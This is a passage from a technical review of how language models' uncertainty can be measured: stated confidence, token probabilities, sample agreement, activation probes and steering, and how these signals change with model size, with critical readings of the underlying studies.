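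The average for mathematics is less certain than the others. One of its three tasks has only 60 questions, from the AIME competition, and the single-sample AUROC for stated confidence on that task had a standard deviation of 0.08. On the two larger mathematics tasks, going from one stated confidence to the two-sample combination still raised AUROC by 0.07 and 0.09. The most common answer can also change as samples are added, so the rows of the table are not all based on exactly the same answers.

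Zhang and colleagues report a smaller demonstration with GPT-4.1 nano. They drew 16 answers per question and took a vote. Accuracy was 73.1% with equal votes, 75.3% with votes weighted by which of three confidence phrases the model chose, and 78.3% with votes weighted by its confidence scores from 0 to 10. The three conditions used different prompts, so the answers themselves may have improved as well as the weighting.

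### What it means for the signal to be in the words

In most of these experiments, stated confidence contains some information about whether an answer is correct, but sometimes only a little. The AUROC was 0.702 in Kim and Kang's models but 0.554 for Gemma 3 4B, and self-reports in Mason and Anand's experiment were below chance. Whether stated confidence is informative at all depends on the model, the questions and the prompt.

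Whether stated confidence is better than token probabilities depends on the context in which the probabilities are measured. When a model judges its own answer, the fairest context is the prompt that produced the answer, because both signals then come from the same reply. In that comparison, the token score was ahead by an average of 0.055 in models with 7 to 9 billion parameters.

The words might also contain information that the token probabilities lack. The gains from adding stated confidence to agreement among samples make this plausible, but agreement is not a token score. A direct test would add stated confidence to the token score of the same answer, read in the prompt that produced it, and check whether AUROC rises. (How a model computes the number it states is a separate question, which requires access to its activations.)

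The prompt is therefore part of a signal's location, along with its position, level of aggregation and channel. Suppose one study scores a small model's answers after a bare question and finds stated confidence better than token probability, while another scores a large model's answers in the prompt that produced them and finds the opposite. The difference would not be evidence that the signal moves as models grow, because Kim and Kang obtained both results from the same models and answers.

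## Probes and interventions inside the model

A model's activations produce both its stated confidence and its token probabilities, but they may also contain information about an answer that doesn't show up in either. Researchers use probes to look for this information and interventions to test what effect it has on the model's output.

Most of the probes in this section read the residual stream, the vector that every layer adds to at each token position. If a probe can predict from this vector which answers are right, the vector contains information that correlates with correctness, but this doesn't show that the model uses that information. For example, a probe that associates obscure names with errors may work even if nothing later in the network depends on how obscure a name is.

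An intervention changes the activations and measures the effect on the output. Steering adds a vector $v$, with strength $\alpha$, to the activation $h$ at some layer:

$$h' = h + \alpha v$$

Patching replaces an activation with one from another run of the model, and ablation replaces it with an average or deletes part of it. If the output changes as predicted, and similar changes elsewhere have little effect, the output depends on the part researchers altered.

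### Probes on right and wrong answers

In *The Confidence Manifold*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) used both methods on 11 models with 124 million to 14 billion parameters. Their main dataset was TruthfulQA, whose 817 questions come with right answers and with wrong ones that repeat common misconceptions. They fed these answers to the models (teacher forcing) and trained a probe on the activations at the last token. The probe's AUROC ranged from 0.80 for the smallest model, GPT-2, to 0.97 for Llama 3.2 3B.

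For four of the models, they also report signals from the output. The table gives AUROCs on TruthfulQA.

| Signal | GPT-2 124M | GPT-2 355M | Mistral 7B | Qwen2 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P(True) | 0.44 | 0.45 | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| Token entropy | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.52 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.56 | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.58 |
| Probe without labels | 0.54 | 0.61 | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| Probe with labels | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.92 | 0.94 |

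The output signals look nearly useless here in large part because TruthfulQA concentrates on questions where a model is likely to repeat a popular error with confidence. On three more ordinary question sets, P(True) for Qwen2 7B scored 0.93 to 0.95, about the same as a method that reads the activations (0.91 to 0.97). Cho and colleagues say they are not claiming that internal signals are better in general. Their figures for P(True) on TruthfulQA are also hard to rely on, since they give 0.64 for Qwen2 7B in one comparison and 0.48 in another.

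The design puts semantic entropy at a particular disadvantage, because in its usual form it depends only on the question and so gives the right and wrong answers the same value. The labelled probe also has an advantage, because it was trained on other TruthfulQA answers. This doesn't explain the whole gap in the two larger models, where a probe whose direction was found without correctness labels still reached 0.80 and 0.85.

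The signal has a simple structure. Cho and colleagues compressed the activations to between two and eight dimensions and computed the average position of the right answers, $\mu_c$, and of the wrong ones, $\mu_i$. They then scored an answer at position $x$ by its distance from each:

$$\mathrm{conf}(x) = \frac{e^{-\lVert x-\mu_c\rVert}}{e^{-\lVert x-\mu_c\rVert} + e^{-\lVert x-\mu_i\rVert}}$$

An answer at distance 1 from the first average and 2 from the second scores 0.73. This rule's AUROC was within 0.02 of a trained probe's. For GPT-2, 25 labelled examples gave an AUROC of 0.69, and 100 gave 0.76.

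However, the direction that separates right answers from wrong ones differs between datasets. Probes trained only on TruthfulQA had average AUROCs of 0.39 to 0.66 on three other datasets. On a fourth, HaluEval, they scored 0.18 to 0.47, below chance, although probes trained on HaluEval reached 0.99. Training on several datasets raised the average AUROC on unseen datasets to between 0.73 and 0.91 in models with at least a billion parameters, but only to between 0.50 and 0.56 in the GPT-2 models. Size may not explain this difference, because every model below a billion parameters was a base model and every larger one was instruction-tuned.

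The same problem affects the position of the best layer, which was the last layer in the GPT-2 models and between 46% and 75% of the way through the network in the larger ones. Comparing only final layers would therefore underestimate the probe signal in the larger models.

Cho and colleagues steered instruction-tuned models along the probe's direction while the models wrote their own answers. Without steering, Qwen2 7B got 56% of 617 held-out TruthfulQA questions wrong. Steering towards "correct" lowered this to 52%, and steering the other way raised it to 61%. Random and perpendicular directions changed the error rate by less than one percentage point. Five other models showed the same pattern, with differences of 2.8 to 10 percentage points between the two steering directions.

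The direction therefore affects what the models write, but a four-point improvement is small for a direction that separates supplied answers with an AUROC of 0.94. Adding one fixed vector to every token is a crude test, so the models may use the information more than the small effect suggests. Some of the improvement could come from a general shift towards sceptical answers, which TruthfulQA tends to reward.

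### Detecting an error and predicting a failure

Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026), in *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, found probes that were almost perfect at one task but useless at a closely related one. They built 1,400 traces from 500 arithmetic problems with two to four steps. In 900 of the traces, they replaced an intermediate result with a wrong one, such as a number one too high or ten times too large, and carried the mistake through any later steps they supplied. They tested Qwen2.5 3B, Llama 3.2 3B, Llama 3.1 8B, and Qwen3 4B with and without extended reasoning.

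Goel and colleagues trained probes that distinguished traces with a planted error from clean ones, with an AUROC above 0.98 in all five variants. The best signal from the token probabilities had an AUROC between 0.57 and 0.69. When they left one type of error out of the training data, the probes still detected it with an AUROC above 0.91, so detection did not depend only on patterns specific to the error types in training.

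The researchers then used the same probe scores to predict which planted errors would lead to a wrong final answer. AUROC was 0.47 to 0.53, which is close to chance. Every trace in this second test contains an error, so a good error detector gives nearly all of them similarly high scores, which are little use for ranking them. A probe trained to predict wrong final answers might have found a signal that this one missed.

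Goel and colleagues also used a narrow definition of failure, counting one only if the model got the answer wrong with the planted error and right without it. The standard models solved only 23% to 31% of the problems without a planted error, and the paper's formula counts a problem that a model got wrong both times as a non-failure. The near-chance result therefore does not show whether the probe could tell right final answers from wrong ones.

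The sample for this test may also have been small. The results on model behaviour cover 258 traces per model, and the reported percentages are consistent with 86 problems in three conditions. If the failure test used the same problems, each model could have failed on at most about 27 of them. The margin of error on each AUROC would then be around 0.13, too wide to rule out a weak signal.

Stated confidence did no better, because when Goel and colleagues asked for a confidence score, the models used almost only the two ends of the scale, and the answers at each end were wrong about equally often. The researchers also had the models regenerate the step with the planted error. This reduced the share of corrupted traces that the probe flagged from 96–100% to 32–39%, but accuracy did not improve in proportion. The planted error probably did not cause the wrong answer in most of these traces, given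 how often the models failed without one.

A probe's AUROC for detecting errors therefore doesn't indicate how well it predicts failures. Predicting failures requires training and testing the probe on failures.

### How much of the signal the output already contains

Even a probe trained on the right target may only recover information already available in the output. Activations in the middle layers help produce the token probabilities a few layers later, so a probe could do well just by estimating the model's confidence early. *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers* (Carmichael, 2026) measured how much of a probe's signal remains after accounting for that confidence.

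Carmichael's probes predict the loss at each token of Wikipedia text, meaning how improbable the model found the word that came next. The study then controls for two other quantities, the probability of the model's most likely token and the norm (length) of the activation vector. With a single control $c$, the partial correlation between a probe score $s$ and the loss $\ell$ is

$$\rho_{s\ell \cdot c} = \frac{\rho_{s\ell} - \rho_{sc}\,\rho_{\ell c}}{\sqrt{(1-\rho_{sc}^2)(1-\rho_{\ell c}^2)}}$$

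Suppose the probe score has a correlation of 0.5 with the loss, and both have a correlation of −0.6 with output confidence. Controlling for confidence reduces the correlation between probe score and loss to 0.22, so more than half of the apparent signal came from confidence.

For GPT-2, the correlation fell from 0.514 to 0.289 after the controls. Across 14 models from six families, the controls removed an average of 60.3% of the signal, ranging from 43.8% to 75.8%. (One passage of the paper still gives an earlier figure of 57.7% for 13 models.) The percentage may be quite different for probes that predict whether an answer is correct. On TruthfulQA, the output signals that Cho and colleagues tested were close to chance, so those signals can't explain much of the probes' success.

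A stricter test also controls for the predictions of a small network trained on the final layer. The remaining correlation reflects information that a probe can read in the middle of the model but that this network could not recover from the final layer. The table gives both partial correlations for some of the models.

| Model | Confidence and norm controlled | Final-layer prediction also controlled |
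|---|---|---|
| Pythia 410M | 0.105 | 0.043 |
| Pythia 1B | 0.246 | 0.120 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 0.106 | 0.003 |
| Pythia 12B | 0.238 | 0.097 |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 0.215 | 0.059 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.263 | 0.144 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 0.214 | 0.096 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.286 | 0.120 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.091 | 0.031 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.093 | −0.002 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.313 | 0.156 |

Parameter count does not predict these values. In the Llama models, the signal nearly disappears above 1 billion parameters, while in Qwen2.5 it remains from 0.5 to 14 billion. Someone who tested only Llama could easily conclude that larger models lose the signal.

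Carmichael attributes the weak signals in two Pythia sizes to their architecture. Pythia is a good test because its sizes were trained on the same text with nearly the same procedure. The two sizes with weak signals both have 24 layers and 16 attention heads, the parallel units that move information between tokens. A second version of the 1.4B model, trained on text with duplicates removed, gave the same result. In checkpoints saved during training, the 1.4B model had a signal of 0.297 early on and lost it later, while its predictions of text kept improving.

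This is suggestive, but it rests on one combination of layers and heads. Among the eight Pythia sizes, two pairs have matching layer and head counts (the other pair is the 2.8B and 6.9B models). If architecture made no difference, the two lowest values would still fall on one of these pairs about 7% of the time (2 of 28 possible pairs). Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B also have the same width and the same number of layers and heads, yet their signals are 0.313 and 0.093. The title's claim that architecture determines the signal is therefore too strong. Carmichael also attributes the differences between families partly to the training recipe.

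The part of the signal missing from the final layer does not change consistently with model size across families. In GPT-2, it grows from 0.099 at 124 million parameters to 0.174 at 1.5 billion, while the signal after the first controls stays at about 0.28 to 0.29. This is consistent with information moving from the output to the middle of the network as models grow. In Qwen2.5, however, the missing part rises and then falls, and in Pythia it has no steady trend.

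The practical value of the remaining signal looks small. Carmichael applied the Wikipedia-trained probes to three models answering questions from three datasets, and flagged the 20% of answers that looked worst. In seven of the nine combinations, the errors that the probe caught and output confidence missed made up 10.9% to 13.4% of all errors. A random ranking would also catch some of the errors that confidence missed. In the language-modelling test with GPT-2, it would have caught 13.0%, compared with 14.4% for the probe.

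For confidently wrong answers on TruthfulQA, these probes had an AUROC of 0.50 to 0.57, far below what Cho and colleagues found on the same dataset. The two sets of probes were trained on very different labels, and one was applied to the models' own answers while the other was applied to supplied ones. The disagreement isn't surprising, given how badly probes transferred between datasets in the work of Cho and colleagues.

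### How a model computes the confidence it states

When a model writes "90%", it may work out the number at that moment or retrieve something it computed while answering. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* (Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues, 2026) tests these possibilities, mainly in Gemma 3 27B with trivia questions. The prompt contains a question, the model's earlier answer, a newline, and then instructions for rating confidence. The instructions end in a colon, and the model writes its rating after the colon. The model can't use later tokens when it processes the newline, so its computation there can't depend on the request for a rating.

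Steering at the newline still changed the rating, most strongly at layers 21 to 25. Steering at the final colon also did, most strongly at layers 30 to 35. Steering at the token after the newline had no effect. The order of the layers suggests that the model forms a confidence value just after the answer and later passes it to the place where it writes the rating.

In the patching experiment, the researchers first replaced the activations of the answer tokens with averages from other questions, which pushed ratings to the lowest class. They then restored the original activation at one position and one layer. Restoring it at the newline partly recovered the original rating, while restoring it at the next token had no effect.

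Restoring a newline activation might bring back the content of the answer rather than a confidence value. To test this, Kumaran and colleagues swapped newline activations between questions. An activation from a low-confidence question lowered the rating of a high-confidence one, and the reverse swap raised the rating of the low-confidence question. Swaps between questions with similar confidence had much less effect. Because the question and answer in the prompt stayed the same, this is strong evidence that the newline activation carries a confidence value.

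The path from the newline to the rating is less certain. With a shortened prompt, blocking the colon's access to the newline changed about 21% of ratings, compared with about 10% for a control position. Blocking its direct access to the question and answer had no more effect than the control. With the full prompt, blocking the newline had no effect, perhaps because the information travels through the more than one hundred tokens between the newline and the colon. Kumaran and colleagues call retrieval the dominant route but not the only one. Even with the short prompt, blocking the newline left most ratings unchanged, so other routes may be important.

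The stored value is not just a copy of the token probabilities. Six measures based on the answer's log-probabilities together explained 10% of the variation in stated confidence, while activations at the newline explained 38%. Interventions at the position that produces the first answer token had no effect on the rating. These results support the idea that stated confidence contains information that token probabilities lack, but that information need not be about correctness. The answer's mean log-probability predicted correctness slightly better than stated confidence did, with an AUROC of 0.75 compared with 0.71.

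### Accuracy and stated confidence as directions

If a model's stated confidence is separate from the estimate of accuracy in its activations, the stated confidence could be wrong even when that estimate is good. Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, argue that this happens in models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. They asked each question 50 times and trained a probe to predict how often the model was right. In the base version of Qwen2.5 7B, the probe's predictions correlated with measured accuracy at 0.80. They trained a second probe to predict stated confidence, using a prompt that asked for a rating but no answer.

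The directions of the two probes were nearly perpendicular, with a cosine similarity below 0.04 at every layer (0 means perpendicular and 1 means the same direction). Miao and Ungar conclude that the model represents accuracy and stated confidence separately.

The low cosine is weaker evidence than it looks. Two random directions in a 4,000-dimensional space typically have a cosine of about ±0.016, so small values are normal. Perpendicular probes can also make the same predictions. For example, if two entries of the activation vector are always equal, a probe that uses only the first will give the same results as a perpendicular probe that uses only the second.

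Miao and Ungar also compared the average difference between high- and low-confidence activations with the average difference between high- and low-accuracy ones. The cosine similarity between the two reached 0.26 when the model only rated its confidence, but fell as low as −0.63 when it solved the problem and rated its confidence in the same reply. They interpret this as reasoning interfering with the confidence signal. A negative cosine does not necessarily mean that higher ratings generally go with lower accuracy, which would give stated confidence an AUROC below 0.5. Kim and Kang also asked for an answer and a rating in one reply, and found an average AUROC of 0.702 in models of similar size.

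The steering results are more convincing. Adding the confidence direction raised Mistral 7B's average confidence rating on mathematics problems from 65% to 99%, and subtracting it lowered the rating to 23%. The effect was weaker for Qwen2.5 7B on TruthfulQA, where the same range of steering strengths moved ratings only from 53% to 64%. These results show that the direction controls the rating, but not that it represents the model's doubt, because Miao and Ungar derived it from prompts that told the model how confident to be.

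They then read the accuracy estimate with one probe and steered the rating to match it, which made calibration four to seven times better. After this correction, the model's stated confidence reflects the probe's estimate. Printing that estimate beside the answer would be simpler, but it would not make the model itself better at reporting doubt.

### Whether models act on their confidence

Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, tested whether a confidence signal affects a model's decision to abstain or only its confidence ratings. They first had models answer 1,000 factual multiple-choice questions and measured the probability of each chosen option. They then asked the same questions with an extra option to abstain.

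GPT-4o abstained on 56.6% of the questions, and its earlier confidence predicted which ones much better than the difficulty of the question did. A rise of 0.1 in confidence reduced the chance of abstaining by about 12 percentage points. Stated confidence also helped to predict abstention in all four models they analysed, even after taking token probabilities into account. (They left out a fifth, Llama 3.1 70B, because it abstained on only 4% of questions.)

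Confidence was still far from the only influence on whether the model abstained. It predicted whether GPT-4o's answers were correct with an AUROC of 0.90. If GPT-4o had abstained on exactly the 56.6% of questions where it was least confident, about 94% of its remaining answers should have been correct, assuming normally distributed scores. Instead, 69.1% were correct, up from 63.7% without the option to abstain.

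For the causal test, Kumaran and colleagues steered Gemma 3 27B. Abstention was 66.5% with the strongest push towards low confidence and 7.0% with the strongest push towards high confidence. The size of this effect owes something to how they built the steering vector. They contrasted questions with a large and a small margin

$$m = \max_i C_i - C_{\text{abstain}}$$

where $C_i$ is the probability of each real option and $C_{\text{abstain}}$ that of abstaining. The vector therefore partly represents the choice to abstain itself, and adding it would change that choice even if the model had no general sense of whether it was right.

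The same issue affects their analysis of why steering worked. They attribute 67% of the effect to a shift in confidence from abstaining to the real options, but the probability of the abstention option almost determines whether the model picks it. The experiment shows that activations just before the answer control abstention, but it is weaker evidence that a general estimate of correctness does.

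In a final phase, the researchers instructed the models to abstain whenever their confidence was below a stated threshold. The wording used with the other models had no significant effect on Gemma, so the researchers tried 20 paraphrases and kept the one with the highest abstention rate at a threshold of 100%. The wording of the instruction can therefore affect whether a model acts on its confidence.

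### Neurons that adjust confidence near the output

The last layers can also change token probabilities without changing which answer the model favours. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (2024) describes "entropy neurons", which do this through the final normalization step. This step divides the activations by a measure of their overall size before they become logits. If a neuron adds a large component that barely affects the logits directly, the overall size grows and all the logits shrink.

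If the size doubles, the logits halve, which has the same effect as raising the temperature from 1 to 2. In the example of Australia's capital, the probability of Sydney would drop from 0.55 to 0.40 and entropy would rise from 1.60 to 1.88 bits. Token entropy therefore depends both on how much higher the network scores one token than another and on a late adjustment to the scale.

The paper also describes "token frequency neurons", which move the output towards or away from how often each token occurs in text generally. With $p$ for the model's output and $q$ for these general frequencies, the distance between them is

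$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_v p(v) \log \frac{p(v)}{q(v)}$$

This distance tends to be smaller when the model's entropy is high. This is expected, because when the context gives almost no information about the next word, a model can do little better than favor common words. The researchers tested five of these neurons by removing them and measuring the change in loss. The change was smaller when they prevented the output from moving along the token frequency direction, which indicates that the neurons affect loss partly through that movement.

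These neurons could make comparisons between models misleading. If one model's last layer shrinks all logits more than another's, its entropy will be higher and its calibration will differ, but its AUROC could stay the same. The published examples come from older and fairly small models, such as GPT-2 Small and Pythia 410M, so it is unclear how strong the effect is in current models.

### Whether a high probe score means that a model knows

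Attention copies information to many positions, so a probe can read a copy that the model does not use for the behaviour in question. In the experiments on stated confidence, Kumaran and colleagues could read correctness and stated confidence even from positions where interventions had no effect, including the token after the newline. This is a reason not to conclude from a probe alone that a model "knows" its answer is wrong but fails to say so, a claim often made in papers on probes.

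The place where a probe can read a signal can therefore differ from the place where the model uses it. A signal that a probe can read is enough to flag doubtful answers. Claiming that a model knows something and withholds it requires evidence of where the model uses the signal, and that the signal there tracks whether the answer is right. For stated confidence, there is good evidence of where the model uses the signal, but the resulting rating predicts correctness only moderately well. For misconceptions, Cho and colleagues found a direction that tracks correctness closely, but steering along it changed few answers.

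The difference also affects what counts as a lie. Under Ren and colleagues' definition, a model that answers Sydney to every neutral question about Australia's capital has made an honest mistake, even if a probe marks the answer as false. Calling it a lie would require defining belief by the probe's output, and a direction that only slightly affects the model's answers is a poor basis for that definition.

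The causal evidence does not show whether the place where a model stores its confidence changes with size within one model family. The newline result held in Qwen2.5 7B and, for most of the tests, in Magistral Small, a reasoning model with 24 billion parameters, but these two models and Gemma 3 27B come from three different developers.

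## The same measures on models of different sizes

In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), Kadavath and colleagues applied the same measures of uncertainty to models of different sizes, up to 52 billion parameters, all from a single developer. The larger models gave well-calibrated probabilities on multiple-choice and true-or-false questions when the format was suitable. P(True), the probability a model assigns to its own answer being true, also improved with size. Most of that work used models trained only to predict the next token, so the results may not carry over to current chat models.

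A signal that gets stronger with size has not necessarily become the best one. Write $A_\ell(s)$ for the AUROC of a signal at location $\ell$ in a model of size $s$. The signal gets stronger if $A_\ell(s)$ rises with $s$. The better of two locations $a$ and $b$ changes only if the difference

$$D(s) = A_a(s) - A_b(s)$$

changes sign. Suppose token probability improves from 0.60 to 0.80 and stated confidence from 0.55 to 0.70. Both signals are stronger and the gap has doubled, but token probability is the better place to look at both sizes. A study that measures only one location can't detect a change of location at all.

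### Answer entropy in Qwen models

The simplest size comparison uses the entropy of the answer token. *When an LLM Is Apprehensive About Its Answers* (Sychev, Goncharov and colleagues, 2025) measured it on the roughly 12,000 questions of MMLU-Pro. The models answered with only an option number, which takes one or two tokens, so there was no long reply to dilute the signal. A separate large model rated how many reasoning steps each question needed. The table gives AUROCs.

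| Questions | Qwen 1.5B | Qwen 72B | Phi-4 | Mistral 24B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.70 | 0.77 | 0.58 | 0.52 |
| Biology | 0.79 | 0.83 | 0.73 | 0.65 |
| Psychology | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.61 | 0.65 |
| Mathematics | 0.63 | 0.73 | 0.55 | 0.54 |
| Law | 0.58 | 0.69 | 0.50 | 0.57 |
| Few reasoning steps | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.59 | 0.58 |
| Many reasoning steps | 0.61 | 0.73 | 0.53 | 0.53 |

With this many questions, the margin of error on the overall values is about 0.01, so the improvement from 0.70 to 0.77 is very unlikely to be due to chance. The gain was larger on questions that need many steps (0.12) than on those that need few (0.08). This may be because the larger model can do more of the calculation before it writes its first token, so its probabilities depend more on the problem.

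Sychev and colleagues conclude that entropy predicts errors in biology but hardly at all in mathematics. They cite figures from Phi-4, 0.73 for biology and 0.55 for mathematics. In the 72-billion-parameter Qwen model, the figure for mathematics was also 0.73, so the conclusion depends heavily on the model.

Across model families, parameter count predicts very little about a model's score. Phi-4 (14 billion parameters) and the Mistral model (24 billion) both scored below the Qwen model with 1.5 billion. The Mistral model's low score is hard to interpret because the paper calls it an instruction-tuned version in one place and a base version in another. Calibration didn't track size either. The curves looked best for the smallest model, though they partly reflect how the researchers converted entropy into confidence.

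### Small models that look certain

Mudgal reached a much more pessimistic conclusion about small models. Each was paired with at least one larger model that could take over doubtful questions. Mean token entropy was below 0.01 bits for both right and wrong answers in 32 of 35 combinations of dataset and model pair. Several pairs shared a small model, so the 35 combinations include only four different small models, with 0.36 to 1 billion parameters.

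In the main example, a model answered "D" at zero token entropy but gave D, A, B, D and C when sampled again. If D had a probability of 0.999, the chance of three or more other letters in five samples would be about $10 \times 0.001^3$, or one in 100 million. The sampling settings make this result even less plausible, because Mudgal sampled only from the most likely tokens, stopping once their combined probability reached 95%. D alone would pass that threshold, so every sample would have to be D.

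This confirms that the example's token entropy and semantic entropy describe different distributions, perhaps because the software extracted the wrong letter from some replies. If the software computed entropy after the filter, any token with a probability above 95% would count as certain, which would also explain why so many values are exactly zero.

When a model answers directly with one letter, token entropy and semantic entropy should agree. Each letter is its own meaning, so semantic entropy is just a rough estimate of the token entropy from a few samples. The two can differ if the model writes something first. Let $R$ be the text before the answer $A$ to a question $x$. Then

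$$H(A \mid x) = H(A \mid R, x) + I(A; R \mid x)$$

The left side is the uncertainty that repeated sampling detects. The first term on the right is the average entropy at the answer given the preceding text, and the last term, the mutual information, is the uncertainty about which line of reasoning the model will take. Suppose a model's working leads to 42 half the time and 36 the other half, and it always repeats the result it reached. The entropy at the answer is then zero, while the entropy over samples is one bit. Both measurements are correct because they measure different quantities.

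The claim that right and wrong answers had the same entropy also depends on unreliable labels. WinoGrande gives two options per question, so guessing should score about 50%, but Llama 3.2 1B scored 0% and Qwen2.5 0.5B scored 5% to 8%. The grading software probably missed many correct answers. Each combination also had only 20 to 50 questions.

Mudgal sent questions with high semantic entropy to the larger of two paired models to show that semantic entropy works where token entropy fails. SmolLM2 360M gained an average of 26 percentage points when paired with Phi-3.5-mini, but only 3 when paired with SmolLM2 1.7B. Sending questions to a better model helps even when they are picked at random, but none of the seven methods compared picked them that way. Semantic entropy also failed for Gemma 3 1B, which repeated its wrong answers so consistently that its semantic entropy stayed near zero.

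Mean token entropy can be a poor signal in larger models too. *When Does Confidence Reveal Problem Difficulty?* (Bao, Cui and colleagues, 2026) tested models of 8 billion parameters and more on two sets of competition mathematics problems. Mean token entropy had an average correlation of 0.24 to 0.26 with the share of other models that got a problem wrong, compared with 0.51 for semantic entropy, which the researchers had for only four of the eight models on each set. The problems other models get wrong aren't necessarily the ones a model gets wrong itself, but the result suggests that averaging over a long solution is a problem at any size.

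The better evidence therefore suggests that token signals are weak but present in very small models. Qwen 1.5B had an AUROC of 0.70 on direct answers.

### Several signals on the same answers

*Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models* (Tao, Dong and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to directly testing whether the best place to look for uncertainty changes with model size. The researchers ran 80 models on MMLU-Pro with a prompt that asked for a short explanation, an option letter and a confidence from 0 to 100, and told the model to hedge if it was unsure. From each reply they took the geometric mean of the token probabilities, the stated confidence, and a rating of the hedging. Llama 4 Maverick, a much larger model, rated the hedging after the researchers removed the stated confidence.

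For the Qwen3 series, they also sampled ten more answers per question and measured how many agreed with the original answer. The table gives AUROCs. The 30B model is a mixture of experts that uses 3 billion parameters per token.

| Qwen3 model | Token probability, whole reply | Stated number | Hedging | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 0.570 | 0.526 | 0.763 | 0.628 |
| 1.7B | 0.616 | 0.584 | 0.778 | 0.698 |
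| 4B | 0.654 | 0.691 | 0.743 | 0.735 |
| 8B | 0.572 | 0.712 | 0.732 | 0.734 |
| 14B | 0.700 | 0.704 | 0.723 | 0.768 |
| 30B | 0.733 | 0.733 | 0.748 | 0.789 |
| 32B | 0.688 | 0.689 | 0.705 | 0.817 |

In the table, the best signal changes from hedging to agreement between 4 and 8 billion parameters, but the small models' high hedging scores are probably misleading. Tao and colleagues noticed that small models often ignored the instructions, that the judge gave those replies low confidence, and that many of them were wrong. This alone could produce the scores in the table. Suppose no reply contains a hedge, and the judge gives badly formatted replies zero confidence and all others the same higher rating. If 60% of wrong replies and 8% of right ones are badly formatted, AUROC is $0.5 + (0.60 - 0.08)/2 = 0.76$.

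The judge may also have detected some of the errors. It was given the question and the model's explanation, and it got 79% of MMLU-Pro right when tested on its own, compared with 25% for Qwen3 0.6B. It was instructed to rate only how certain the reply sounded, but a bad argument could still have lowered the rating. This would also make hedging look most informative in the weakest models.

Without the hedging column, agreement is the best signal at all seven sizes. The stated number overtakes token probability between 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, but the two are practically equal from 14 billion on. Token probability's score dips at 8 billion. A version of the same model with less precise weights scored almost the same, so the dip is unlikely to be random noise, but its cause is unclear.

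The small models' scores also leave out some replies, because Tao and colleagues dropped any from which they couldn't extract an answer or a confidence value. They dropped about 17% of replies on average, and up to 5,000 of 12,032 for Qwen3 0.6B.

Qwen3 can also reason at length before it answers. In this mode, token probability was the best of the three signals from a single reply in all five ordinary (not mixture-of-experts) models from 1.7 to 32 billion parameters, with AUROCs of 0.785 to 0.809. In standard mode, hedging was the best of the three in the same five models.

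### Stated numbers in larger models

The stated number improved with size in other families as well, while hedging stayed roughly level. The table gives AUROCs from the same evaluation.

| Family | Sizes | Stated number | Hedging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 1B, 4B, 12B, 27B | 0.513, 0.616, 0.678, 0.718 | 0.754, 0.757, 0.765, 0.747 |
| Qwen2.5 | 3B, 7B, 14B, 32B | 0.596, 0.642, 0.683, 0.709 | 0.767, 0.725, 0.745, 0.737 |
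| Llama 3.1 | 8B, 70B, 405B | 0.599, 0.638, 0.712 | 0.755, 0.718, 0.729 |

In Gemma 3, the gap between the two shrank from 0.24 to 0.03. The weaker signal got stronger but did not become the best one, although the hedging scores of the smallest models are doubtful for the reasons above.

Calibration improved too, but mostly because the models got more answers right. In Qwen3, the expected calibration error (ECE) of the stated confidence fell from 0.663 at 0.6 billion parameters to 0.228 at 32 billion, while accuracy rose from 24.8% to 69.7%. If a model is overconfident at every level of confidence, its average confidence equals its ECE plus its accuracy. On that assumption, average confidence was 0.91 for the smallest model, 0.93 for the largest, and about 0.90 to 0.93 for those in between. The models therefore seem to have stated about 90% confidence on average at every size.

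AUROC would not have improved if the stated numbers had stayed the same for every answer, so larger models must also have distinguished better between answers within that narrow range.

### Self-verification

P(True) also improved with size within one family, but not across families. In *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (Phalod, 2026), five models answered multiple-choice questions from TruthfulQA and ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions. Each model then judged whether its choice was true. The table compares P(True) with the probability of the chosen option, computed from the summed log-probabilities of the options' tokens.

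| Model | Accuracy, ARC | P(True), ARC | Option probability, ARC | P(True), TruthfulQA | Option probability, TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyLlama 1.1B | 28% | 0.525 | 0.537 | 0.363 | 0.503 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 49% | 0.765 | 0.693 | 0.548 | 0.634 |
| Phi-2 | 53% | 0.759 | 0.693 | 0.608 | 0.659 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 60% | 0.886 | 0.753 | 0.667 | 0.742 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill 8B | 28% | 0.463 | 0.533 | 0.494 | 0.578 |

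Phalod takes the poor result for the 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model as evidence against a simple relationship with scale. The model's low accuracy may explain the result more specifically. It answered 28% of four-option questions correctly, which is barely better than guessing, and a model that is guessing has little basis for judging its answers. Its developers trained it to reason before answering, which this test did not allow. On ARC, P(True) followed accuracy much more closely than it followed parameter count, although five models are too few to establish a rule.

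At both sizes of the Qwen model, P(True) had a higher AUROC than option probability on ARC and a lower one on TruthfulQA. The best location for the signal therefore depended on the task, with no sign that it changed with size. The order was the same with a second prompt for the true-or-false judgement.

Phalod also measured the average error rate as a model answers a growing share of questions, starting with the most confident. By this measure, the better signal on ARC did change with model size. Option probability had the lower average error at 1.5 billion parameters (0.273 against 0.298 for P(True)), but P(True) had the lower average error at 7 billion (0.143 against 0.154). This measure depends on accuracy as well as ranking, and the two signals did not always score the same answers, because P(True) scored the option with the highest average log-probability per token, while option probability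 used the one with the highest total. The reversal could therefore reflect a change in which answers each method chose.

### Size and quantization in a vision-language model

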